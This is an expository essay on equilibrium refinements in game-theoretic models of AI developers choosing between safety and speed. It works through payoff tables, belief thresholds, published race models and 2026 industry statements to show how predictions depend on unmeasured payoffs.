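# Equilibrium refinements under payoff uncertainty in AI safety investment games

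## The prediction problem and the game used to study it

An AI safety investment game is a mathematical model of competition between AI developers, each of which decides how much money, staff or time to devote to safety. Such games often have several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that no developer would want to depart from on its own. For example, every developer may take care in one equilibrium and rush in another. To predict which equilibrium will occur, analysts use equilibrium refinements, rules that reject some equilibria as unreasonable. Analysts apply these rules to the payoffs they have written down, but nobody knows the true payoffs exactly, least of all how much each developer values safety. The prediction may therefore rest on numbers that are slightly or badly wrong.

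The problem became a practical one in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. On 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed slower development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At the end of November, the AI company Anthropic announced that it was postponing the pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that only a law could ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Forecasting whether rival companies will also hold back requires an account of what each would do if it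 expected the others to hold back, and what it would do if it did not.

### Players, actions and payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. In the two-developer game, two AI developers each choose Careful or Rush without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic, and are not estimates about real companies.

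| Own action | Rival's action | Market part | Chance of no disaster | Own payoff | At θ = 5 | At θ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 4 | 1 | 4 + θ | 9 | 10 |
| Careful | Rush | 1 | 1/2 | 1 + θ/2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Rush | Careful | 6 | 1/2 | 6 + θ/2 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Rush | Rush | 3 | 1/4 | 3 + θ/4 | 4.25 | 4.5 |

Each payoff is the sum of two parts. The market part is what the developer earns from its position against its rival. The other part is the developer's safety value, θ, multiplied by the chance that no disaster happens. The safety value is how much the developer gains if disaster is avoided, measured in the same units as the market part, and it can include future profits and concern for other people. Each developer that rushes halves the chance of avoiding disaster.

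In the market, rushing earns a developer 2 more than care, whether the rival is careful (6 against 4) or rushes (3 against 1). If θ were zero, both developers would rush and earn 3 each, although both would earn 4 if they took care. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models in a simulated development race, also uses payoffs with a constant premium on speed. In each round, unsafe development earns a company 1.4 more than safe development, whether the other company is safe (2.4 against 1.0) or unsafe (2.0 against 0.6). The drawback comes only later, as a growing risk that the company loses everything. But two unsafe companies also earn more per round than two safe ones, so before the risk is counted, mutual care would leave both worse off, unlike in the two-developer game.

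Careful and Rush correspond to "cooperate" and "defect" in Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), where a company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at some acceptable level. They concede that two actions are too few, because cooperation comes in degrees and a company can defect without meaning to. Anthropic's postponement, for example, was partial, since by Amodei's account smaller-scale internal research continued during it. Leaving out such half-measures makes the game simple enough to solve by hand.

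### How sure of its rival a careful developer must be

A best response is an action that gives a player its highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. Write p for the probability, in one developer's eyes, that its rival will choose Careful. Askell and colleagues state the condition for cooperating in general form, as a comparison of two expected payoffs. With the numbers of the two-developer game, Careful is a best response when

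p(4 + θ) + (1 − p)(1 + θ/2) ≥ p(6 + θ/2) + (1 − p)(3 + θ/4).

The inequality is easier to read as a comparison of costs and benefits. Care costs 2 in the market in either case. Against a careful rival it raises the chance of no disaster from 1/2 to 1, which is worth θ/2. Against a rushing rival it raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, worth θ/4. The expected benefit is therefore pθ/2 + (1 − p)θ/4, or θ(1 + p)/4, and this must be at least 2. Solving for p gives the belief rule:

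**Careful is a best response when p ≥ 8/θ − 1.**

A higher safety value, θ, lowers the confidence that a developer needs. Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation: trust in the other side, a high payoff from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a bad result when everybody defects. Raising θ by one unit adds 1 to the payoff from mutual care and 1/2 to that from lone care, both of which favour cooperation. It also adds 1/2 to the payoff from rushing alone and 1/4 to that from mutual rushing, both of which should discourage it. The changes that favour cooperation are larger at every value of p, so in this game the net effect of raising θ is always to favour care.

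The rule also depends on how the two developers' risks combine. Suppose each developer that chose Rush lowered the chance of avoiding disaster by 3/8, so that the chance was 1, 5/8 or 1/4 with zero, one or two developers rushing, instead of 1, 1/2 or 1/4. Care would then be worth 3θ/8 whatever the rival did, so beliefs about the rival would not matter, and both developers would switch from Rush to Careful at θ = 16/3. The coordination problem in the rest of the analysis comes from the assumption that one developer's care is worth more when the other is careful too.

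### Three ranges of the safety value

Suppose now that both developers have the same θ and both know it. An action is dominant if it is the best response to everything the rival might do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each developer's action is a best response to the other's. The equilibrium is strict if each developer would do worse by switching alone.

When θ is below 4, the minimum probability in the belief rule is above 1. No belief can meet it, so Rush is dominant and the only equilibrium has both developers rushing. When θ is above 8, the minimum is below 0, so every belief meets it, Careful is dominant, and the only equilibrium has both taking care. Between 4 and 8, neither action is dominant. Each developer does best by matching the other, so both outcomes are strict equilibria. At exactly 4 or 8, both outcomes are still equilibria, but one is no longer strict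 because a developer would do equally well by switching actions.

The middle range contains another equilibrium, in which each developer randomises, choosing Careful with probability 8/θ − 1, which leaves the other indifferent. This equilibrium is not strict, and it is an odd prediction because developers that value safety more would be careful less often. The probability of choosing Careful falls from 0.6 at θ = 5 to 1/3 at θ = 6.

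The same pattern of three ranges appears in models built quite differently, so finding two equilibria does not necessarily mean that a model is strange. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their development speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the danger from outrunning safety is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium but pacing (developing capabilities only as fast as safety advances) is not. At intermediate danger both are equilibria, and at high danger pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The firms lose only future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh remark that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of society's losses, and a larger θ has the same effect in the two-developer game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026)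 varies the risk that an unsafe developer loses its whole payoff. If developers can choose only "always safe" or "always unsafe", both outcomes are strict equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 0.515 and 0.921. Below that range only the unsafe outcome is an equilibrium, and above it only the safe one is.

Two values in the middle range are worth working through. At θ = 5 a developer facing a careful rival gets 9 from care and 8.5 from rushing. Facing a rushing rival it gets 3.5 from care and 4.25 from rushing. It needs a probability of at least 8/5 − 1 = 0.6 that the rival is careful. At θ = 6 the comparisons are 10 against 9 and 4 against 4.5, and the needed probability falls to 8/6 − 1 = 1/3. Nash equilibrium gives the same list of pure outcomes in both cases, yet at θ = 5 a developer that regards its rival's choice as a coin toss should rush, and at θ = 6 it should take care.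 (Risk dominance, a selection criterion, turns exactly this difference into a prediction.)

At θ = 6, mutual care pays each developer 10 instead of 4.5, but neither can choose the pair of actions, so the higher payoff doesn't guarantee that they will settle on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a couple who lose each other in a department store and would be equally happy to meet on any floor. Each should go to the second floor only if sufficiently confident that the other will, and the other's choice depends on similar confidence about the first. At θ = 6, a developer takes care if it believes there is at least a one-third probability that its rival will. The rival follows the same rule, and the payoff table doesn't determine where this chain of expectations starts.

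Nash equilibrium, a solution concept in game theory, can be read as advice to players or as a forecast of what they will do. Between 4 and 8, it does not predict which outcome will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces the search for refinements to cases like this, in which Nash equilibrium gave no unique or compelling answer. The refined concepts often rested on intuitive judgements about rational play.

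### Types, Bayesian games and common knowledge

So far, both developers have known all the payoffs. That knowledge hardly matters outside the middle range, where a developer with θ = 3 rushes and one with θ = 9 takes care, whatever it believes about its rival. Within the middle range, a developer's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and that expectation depends on what the rival's payoffs might be.

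Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave the standard way of modelling this. His example is two firms competing on price, neither of which knows the other's costs or financial resources, or how much the other knows about its own. A firm's choice depends on what it expects the other's payoffs to be (a first-order expectation), on what it thinks the other expects about its own payoffs (second-order), and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by putting all of a player's private information into its type. In the two-developer game, a type is a value of θ together with beliefs about the rival. In a Bayesian game, chance draws the types, each player learns only its own, and each chooses the best action given the probabilities it assigns to the others' types.

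In Harsanyi's main case, the device requires that all players know the joint probability distribution from which chance draws the types, and that their differing beliefs all derive from it. Two laboratories with different theories of each other's motives may not share such a distribution. Harsanyi treats that possibility separately.

Harsanyi also argued that ignorance about other features of a game reduces to ignorance about payoffs. A developer might not know how likely a disaster is or how much its rival would mind one. Either way, the developer is uncertain about the rival's payoff, because the table contains only the product of the two.

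Something is mutual knowledge if everybody knows it. It is common knowledge if everybody also knows that everybody knows it, and so on at every level. If each student in a class has heard privately that the instructor will be late, that fact is mutual knowledge, and it becomes common knowledge when one of them says it aloud to the class. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Many signatories presumably already thought coordination might be needed, and their signatures made that view visible to the rest.

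### Whose doubt, and about what

"Nobody knows the payoffs" can mean at least three things, each of which affects a prediction differently. They all differ from uncertainty about what the rival will do, which a developer at θ = 6 faces even when the payoffs are common knowledge.

**The analyst may doubt the payoffs while the developers do not.** Suppose θ is common knowledge among the developers, but the analyst knows only that it lies between 5 and 9. Mutual care is an equilibrium at every value in that interval, and mutual rushing is one at values up to 8. The analyst cannot yet say which will happen, but this ignorance does not affect the developers' conduct. Better measurement would help, though the available evidence is thin. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic gave up revenue or parts of its commercial lead "at many points" to serve its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second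 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, but neither remark gives a value for θ.

**A developer may be unsure of its rival's payoffs.** Suppose the rival has θ = 3 or θ = 9 with equal probability. The first type rushes and the second takes care, so the developer should expect care with probability 1/2. If its own θ is 6, it needs a probability of only 1/3 to take care, so it does. If its own θ is 5, it needs 0.6, so it rushes. If the probability of the θ = 3 rival rises to 0.7, the developer with θ = 6 also rushes, although its own payoffs have not changed. This uncertainty changes behaviour, so an analyst must include it in the model instead of adding a margin of error at the end.

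**A developer may doubt what its rival believes.** Suppose that developers A and B both have θ = 6 and each knows the other's value for certain. A nevertheless thinks it 80 per cent likely that B is 90 per cent sure A has θ = 3. If B did believe this, it would expect care from A with probability at most 0.1, below the 1/3 it needs to take care itself, and would rush. A therefore expects care from B with probability at most 0.2 and rushes too, even though B actually knows A's value. Both values of θ are mutual knowledge here. If they were common knowledge, mutual care would be a strict equilibrium. An analyst who measured both safety values perfectly would still not know why A rushed.

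## Writing down the payoffs: what models assume and what is known about developers

Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends on their payoffs. If rushing is dominant, the game has one equilibrium and no refinement is needed. If each developer does best by matching the other, the game has two strict equilibria and the prediction depends on the refinement. The modeller's choice of payoffs therefore determines much of the result, and it often involves assuming a value for something nobody has measured. The LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual label and includes sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom.

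### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers working in rounds towards one large prize. Safe work costs something in every round, and unsafe work is s times as fast. Each round also yields a small benefit, which the developers share in proportion to their speed. An unsafe developer forfeits its share if it is caught. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

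In a short race, the prize outweighs the benefits of the individual rounds. Suppose each developer is either always safe or always unsafe, and payoffs are scaled so that each developer averages 1 per round when both are safe. A safe developer facing an unsafe one gets roughly 0 because it loses the prize. Its unsafe rival gets 2s(1 − p_r) because it takes the whole prize instead of half, finishes in fewer rounds, and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − p_r. If both are unsafe, each gets s(1 − p_r).

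Mutual safety is better for both developers than mutual unsafety when p_r is above 1 − 1/s. It is an equilibrium only when p_r is at least 1 − 1/(2s), since otherwise each developer would gain by cutting corners alone. At s = 1.5, the value Han and colleagues use in their examples, the two thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3. Between these thresholds the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 2/3 it is a coordination game, because mutual unsafety also remains an equilibrium until the setback is nearly certain.

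Han and colleagues divide the range differently. They assume that developers imitate whoever does well, and find a "dilemma zone" at risks between 0.33 and 0.78, where safety would be better for both developers but imitation leads to unsafe development. Their payoffs imply that this zone contains two kinds of game. At a risk of 0.5, no safe equilibrium exists, so a regulator would have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties. At 0.7, a safe equilibrium exists but imitation selects against it, so changing what developers expect of each other might be enough.

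The length of the race matters as much as the risk. Suppose the setback probability is 0.6, the chance of detection in each round is 10 per cent, and the prize (10,000), the benefit per round (4) and the cost of safety (1) take the paper's example values. In a race of 100 rounds, two safe developers average 51 each per round, and two unsafe developers average 31. If only one is safe, it averages less than 1 and its unsafe rival about 61, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In a race of a million rounds, a developer facing a safe rival averages 1.0 if it is safe and 0.87 if it is unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it averages 0.84 if safe and 0.80 if unsafe. Safety is now the dominant strategy, so two analysts who agree about the danger but disagree about how near the prize is would be studying different games.

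The short-race thresholds do not depend on the size of the prize, because a developer that suffers a setback is assumed to lose exactly what it would otherwise have won. A bigger prize therefore raises the temptation and the potential loss together. This is a strong assumption, since a developer could lose more than its winnings in a disaster.

### A moratorium between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, treat the loss as a separate quantity. Two states each decide whether to race towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant work, or to pause and maximise safety. Winning safely is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. An uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states C, whichever of them built it. A state's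 expected payoff is

P(win) × [q − (1 − q)C] + P(lose) × [q′(1 − W) − (1 − q′)C],

where q is the chance that its own system stays under control if it wins, and q′ is the same for its rival. A pausing state has q = 1. A racing state has q = 0.85 and a better chance of winning.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the paper's scale). A state that races against a pausing rival then wins with probability 0.818. The formula gives these payoffs at two values of C:

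| Own policy | Rival's policy | Own payoff at C = 1 | Own payoff at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Race | Pause | 0.572 | 0.450 |
| Pause | Race | 0.060 | −0.063 |
| Race | Race | 0.275 | 0.125 |

At C = 1, racing is better against either policy, although both states would prefer a mutual pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 2, racing is still better against a racing rival, but pausing is better against a pausing one, so mutual racing and mutual pausing are both strict equilibria. Pausing becomes the better reply to a pausing rival at C ≈ 1.59, where 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C) equals 0.5. Above C ≈ 8.86, pausing is dominant. The two-developer game goes through the same three stages when θ crosses 4 and 8.

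Roussel and colleagues call these stages Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Their fourth world, Subversion, requires unequal capabilities. If C stays at 2 but one state's lead is large enough for it to win 88 per cent of the time when both choose the same policy, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does, while the laggard does best to race. The game then has one equilibrium instead of two, although the loss from disaster is unchanged.

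The other inputs move the boundary too. If a rival's victory is less bad, at W = 0.7, the coordination game between equals begins at C ≈ 0.81 instead of 1.59. If racing carries a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, it begins at C ≈ 2.93, and C = 2 is a prisoner's dilemma again. In this model a safer race is also slower, which reduces the effect. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues draw from surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters of this magnitude, while median forecasts of human extinction were around 5 per cent.

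They argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, so a stable moratorium may be closer than critics assume. Their evidence of growing concern includes the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the founding of government AI safety institutes. But C is the ratio of the loss from disaster to the value of winning, and the perceived value of winning may have risen too. Public opinion polls are also weak evidence of how a government would weigh the two.

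### Competing firms

In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive work. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

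This assumption limits how much fear of disaster can affect a firm's decision. A firm compares its payoffs with and without its own participation, so any loss it would suffer either way cancels out. The same effect is weaker in the two-developer game, where care is worth only half as much against a rushing rival as against a careful one.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier written down a simpler payoff. Each player chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology. Player i receives

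(1 − F) × wᵢ × vᵢ − F,

where F is the probability of catastrophe, wᵢ the player's chance of winning if there is none, and vᵢ the value it puts on winning compared with a catastrophic loss of 1. The loosest restraint chosen by anyone determines F. A player that is stricter than its rivals therefore weakens its own position without making anybody safer, so in every pure equilibrium all players choose the same level.

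Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium. Whether a more careful level is also an equilibrium depends only on the player with the highest v, because that player has the most to gain by deviating. An analyst who had measured every other developer's preferences would still not know which careful equilibria exist. If even a small technological edge decides the contest, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium, however little the players value winning.

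The two models differ on how competition affects risk. In Polborn's model, developers act less recklessly when they have more rivals, because slightly loosening safety is less likely to change who wins. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed and raises the risk. Polborn is an author of both, so the difference comes from the modelling assumptions rather than from rival schools of thought.

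Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the incentives to race. Each AI laboratory chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research, and its payoff is

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

H is the danger accumulated across the industry, r the monthly discount rate and T the laboratory's arrival date. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, p the chance of winning it, and B what the laboratory is worth without the prize. A catastrophe reduces the payoff to zero, so the laboratory's private loss is its own stake, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The payoff excludes losses to everyone else.

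Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a laboratory would accept it. Under a rule binding the whole industry, the month is worthwhile if it cuts accumulated hazard by at least r, or 0.25 per cent. A laboratory racing against N − 1 others requires a cut of Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the required cut is about 8.3 per cent. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

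Gan based the last figure on an assumption rather than a measurement of competitive pressure. He assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing power to research, then chose κ to reproduce that share. He also assumed a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Repeating the exercise with a 25 per cent chance gives a total requirement of 1.7 per cent instead of 8.3.

Even the direction of a rival's response to restraint depends on the ratio of Π to B, which has not been measured. In Gan's model, if three laboratories start at equal speeds and one slows slightly, the others slow too when Π is more than three times B and speed up when it is less. Gan's baseline sets Π at exactly three times B. In the two-developer game, by contrast, one developer's care always strengthens the other's reason to take care. A voluntary pledge to keep to the industry's best common pace also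 fails in Gan's model, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The model's laboratories each choose one constant research share and cannot react to events, and Gan acknowledges that letting them react could change the results.

### The numbers nobody has measured

The formulas require values for five things, though some models build one of them in by assumption.

| Quantity | Han and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Polborn | Gan |
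|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of winning | Prize, compared with benefits per round | Set to 1 | v | Π, compared with B |
| Private loss from disaster | Own earnings | C | Set to 1 | Own final stake |
| Probability of disaster | p_r | 15% if the winner raced | F, rising with the loosest restraint | 75% or 25% at full speed |
| Dislike of a rival's victory | None beyond the lost prize | W | None beyond the lost prize | None beyond the lost prize |
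| Discount rate | None | None | None | 0.25% a month, assumed |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical market size raises the same difficulty. To tell whether the real industry is above or below that size, an analyst would have to know whether reaching AGI has positive expected value for a firm, which depends on the value of winning, the loss from doom and the probability of doom.

Firms' revenue and valuations give some indication of what winning is worth, but it is uncertain whether moving first is an advantage at all, as well as how large any advantage is. Askell and colleagues point out that later entrants can build on the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation, and some studies of other industries find that later entrants often do better. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early, when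 moving first is an advantage, or can make them hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

Estimates of the probability of disaster range widely. Gan takes 75 per cent from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and 25 per cent from another group's estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. He also notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. These figures refer to different events over different periods. The relevant probability for predicting a developer's behaviour is the one that developer believes.

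The private loss from disaster is harder still to specify, because it depends on what a company cares about besides money. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as pure profit-seekers, though they do not find this plausible. They regard it as a worst case because they think the other motives of owners and employees will generally favour responsible development. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

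### What developers have said and done

Company policies give some evidence about these preferences. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to its models' capabilities. The new version removed the company's pledge to pause unilaterally. In the two-developer game, taking care whatever the rival does is the best policy only when θ is at least 8, and dropping the pledge suggests that Anthropic does not see itself in that position. The change is consistent both with θ = 3, where a company would rush in any case, and with θ = 7, where it would take care if it were fairly confident that its rivals would.

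The employees' letter of July, *Pacing the Frontier*, also leaves θ uncertain, because the competitive pressure it describes exists in the two-developer game at every θ below 8. Against a rushing rival, a developer with θ = 3 gets 2.5 by taking care and 3.75 by rushing, while one with θ = 6 gets 4 by taking care and 4.5 by rushing. The employees who signed may also value safety more than their companies' decisions reflect.

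In September the largest laboratories endorsed slower development, while Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed it. His stance could reflect a low safety value, a low estimate of the danger (which lowers the value of care), or doubt that others would keep to an agreement. If Polborn is right that the most reckless player determines which careful equilibria exist, the reason for one large developer's dissent matters more than the number of developers that agree. Similarly, in the two-developer game, a developer with θ = 7 that knows its rival has θ = 3 expects it to rush, and so rushes too.

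On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Anthropic and Meta both signed within weeks of disagreeing in public about the pace, so their signatures cannot show which of them values safety more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is limited evidence of how well these work in the long term.

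The costliest act on the record is the most recent, Anthropic's postponement of pre-training in November.

### Why the record bounds θ only loosely

Developers can easily sound careful, and in the two-developer game they all have a reason to. Each developer's payoff is higher if its rival takes care, whatever its own θ or action. A developer with θ = 3 that intends to rush earns 7.5 against a careful rival and 3.75 against a rushing one, so it would want to encourage the rival to slow down.

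A conditional promise has a similar weakness even when it is sincere. Every developer with θ above 4 can truthfully say "We will slow down if the others do," so the promise does not show whether a developer barely prefers mutual care or would take care alone.

Support for a binding law does not show that a developer's θ is above 0. A law that forced both developers to take care instead of rushing would raise each one's payoff from 3 + θ/4 to 4 + θ, a gain of 1 even for a developer with θ = 0. Bueno de Mesquita draws a similar lesson from his own model in the UChicago Harris article, where he argues that a call for regulation need not be purely public-spirited, since firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

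Actions are better evidence, but they depend on both preferences and beliefs. Polborn recalls the fear in the Manhattan Project that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Taken literally, this means he put no value on winning if it raised the risk at all. Yet he set a limit of about three in a million, the calculated risk came out slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could know such a figure and suggests that 1 per cent might have been a more realistic estimate. Going ahead is consistent with Compton privately believing either figure, but the minimum value of winning that could justify it is more than 3,000 times higher at 1 per cent than at three in a million.

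Under the belief rule, a developer takes care only if θ is at least 8/(1 + p), where p is the probability it assigns to its rival being careful. An analyst who does not know p can infer only that θ is at least 4 if the developer takes care, and at most 8 if it rushes. Every value from 4 to 8, the range with two equilibria, is consistent with either choice.

Real actions are even weaker evidence, because they can have motives outside the model. Anthropic's postponement may reflect concern about disaster, but a company might also delay to protect its reputation, to encourage legislation, or to learn from what happens to its rivals' models, as in Choi and colleagues' analysis of deployment. Similarly, in Gan's model, even perfect observation of the share of computing power that laboratories devote to research would reveal only the product of κ and π. A modest prize that depends heavily on speed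 would therefore look the same as a large prize that depends on it less.

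## Applying refinements, and finding where they depend on exact payoffs

Companies' statements and actions are consistent with any θ between 4 and 8, and mutual care and mutual rushing are both equilibria throughout that range. Game theorists devised refinements to narrow the set of equilibria in such cases. Van Damme (1994) surveys the main ones in *Strategic Equilibrium*. In addition to Nash equilibrium, they typically require that the outcome hold up when players make occasional mistakes, or that no player use a plainly inferior action.

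### Four refinements at θ = 5

In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) proposed trembling-hand perfection, which assumes that players sometimes choose the wrong action by mistake, so every action has a positive probability. In a game with simultaneous choices, an equilibrium is perfect if each player's equilibrium action remains a best response along at least one path by which the probability of mistakes shrinks toward zero. This excludes equilibria that make sense only if the players are completely certain of what the others will do.

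At θ = 5, mutual rushing and mutual care both survive a small chance of mistakes. If a rival that normally rushes takes care by mistake 1 per cent of the time, Rush earns 0.99 × 4.25 + 0.01 × 8.5 = 4.29 and Careful earns 0.99 × 3.5 + 0.01 × 9 = 3.56. If a rival that normally takes care rushes by mistake 1 per cent of the time, Careful earns 8.95 and Rush earns 8.46. By the belief rule, a developer should keep rushing until its rival's mistakes reach 60 per cent, and should keep taking care until they reach 40 per cent.

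Properness, which Myerson (1978) introduced in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, requires players to make worse mistakes far less often than milder ones. If one action earns less than another, its probability may be at most ε times the other's, where ε shrinks to zero. In the two-developer game, each developer has only one possible mistake, so properness and perfection select the same equilibria.

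Another rule removes every player's weakly dominated actions, then repeats this in the smaller game until no such actions remain. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better, and strictly dominated if some alternative always does better. At θ = 5 the rule removes nothing, because Careful is the better reply to Careful and Rush is the better reply to Rush.

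Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed strategic stability in 1986. For a set of equilibria to be stable, the game must have an equilibrium close to the set under every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes. Perfection requires a nearby equilibrium under only one such pattern. Kajii and Morris (2019) explain in *Refinements and higher-order beliefs* that, for a set containing a single equilibrium, stability amounts to strict perfection.

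At θ = 5, all three equilibria survive all four refinements. The two pure equilibria survive because they are strict. A developer that switches alone loses 0.5 if both were taking care and 0.75 if both were rushing, and rare enough mistakes cannot outweigh a fixed loss. The same argument applies to the pure equilibria at every θ strictly between 4 and 8. The mixed equilibrium, in which each developer takes care with probability 0.6, survives because both actions already have positive probability and both developers are indifferent between them, so rare mistakes give neither a reason to change.

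### The knife-edge at θ = 8

At θ = 8 the verdict on mutual rushing changes.

| θ | Careful against Careful | Rush against Careful | Careful against Rush | Rush against Rush | Rush-Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.99 | 11.99 | 9.995 | 4.995 | 4.9975 | Strict equilibrium |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Equilibrium, not strict |
| 8.01 | 12.01 | 10.005 | 5.005 | 5.0025 | Not an equilibrium |

At θ = 8, Careful and Rush both earn 5 against a rushing rival, but Careful earns 2 more against a careful one. Rush is therefore weakly dominated, and one round of removal leaves only mutual care. Perfection also leaves only mutual care. If the rival takes care by mistake with probability ε, Careful earns 5 + 7ε and Rush earns 5 + 5ε, so Careful is better for any ε > 0. Properness and strategic stability rule out mutual rushing for the same reason. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*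 that perfect equilibria of simultaneous games never use weakly dominated actions.

At θ = 7.99 none of these arguments works. Rush earns 0.0025 more than Careful against a rushing rival, about 0.05 per cent of the payoff. Careful becomes the better choice only if the rival mistakenly plays Careful with probability above about 1 in 800. Perfection allows rarer mistakes than that, so mutual rushing survives.

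The reverse happens at the lower boundary, θ = 4, where both actions earn 8 against a careful rival and Rush earns 1 more against a rushing one. Careful is now weakly dominated, so the refinements reject mutual care, which gives each developer 8, in favour of mutual rushing, which gives each 4. At θ = 4.01 mutual care is strict again. The rejections occur at only two points in the range, and no study of a company's preferences could place θ exactly on either.

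A third action helps to distinguish the refinements. Keep θ at 8 and suppose each developer can also be Reckless, abandoning safety work so completely that disaster is certain. These payoffs are again only illustrative:

| Own action | Rival Careful | Rival Rush | Rival Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Rush | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Reckless | 6 | 3 | 1 |

Reckless is worse than Rush against every action, so no developer with these payoffs would choose it. Yet its availability allows mutual rushing to satisfy perfection. Rush earns 2 less than Careful if the rival mistakenly takes care and 2 more if the rival is mistakenly Reckless, so it remains a best response as long as the reckless mistake is at least as common as the careful one. Perfection permits that pattern of mistakes, but properness rules it out because, against a rushing rival, a slip into recklessness lowers a developer's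 payoff by 2 while a slip into care barely lowers it. Strategic stability also rejects mutual rushing, because it requires survival under every pattern of mistakes, including those in which the careful mistake is more common. Iterated removal leaves mutual care after two rounds, removing Reckless first and then Rush.

Whether properness improves on perfection here depends on why mistakes happen. Properness assumes that severe mistakes are much rarer than harmless ones, which the abstract of *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) describes as lacking justification. Among AI developers, the opposite is at least plausible. A laboratory seems more likely to skip safety work by accident than to do too much of it, even though skipping it reduces the laboratory's payoff more in this game.

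### When a nearby game gives a different answer

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1988), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, turned the problem into a general test. An analyst's model is at best an approximation. If refinements rule out an outcome in that model but not in other models arbitrarily close to it, the analyst has reason to reconsider before rejecting the outcome, unless they are completely certain of the exact model.

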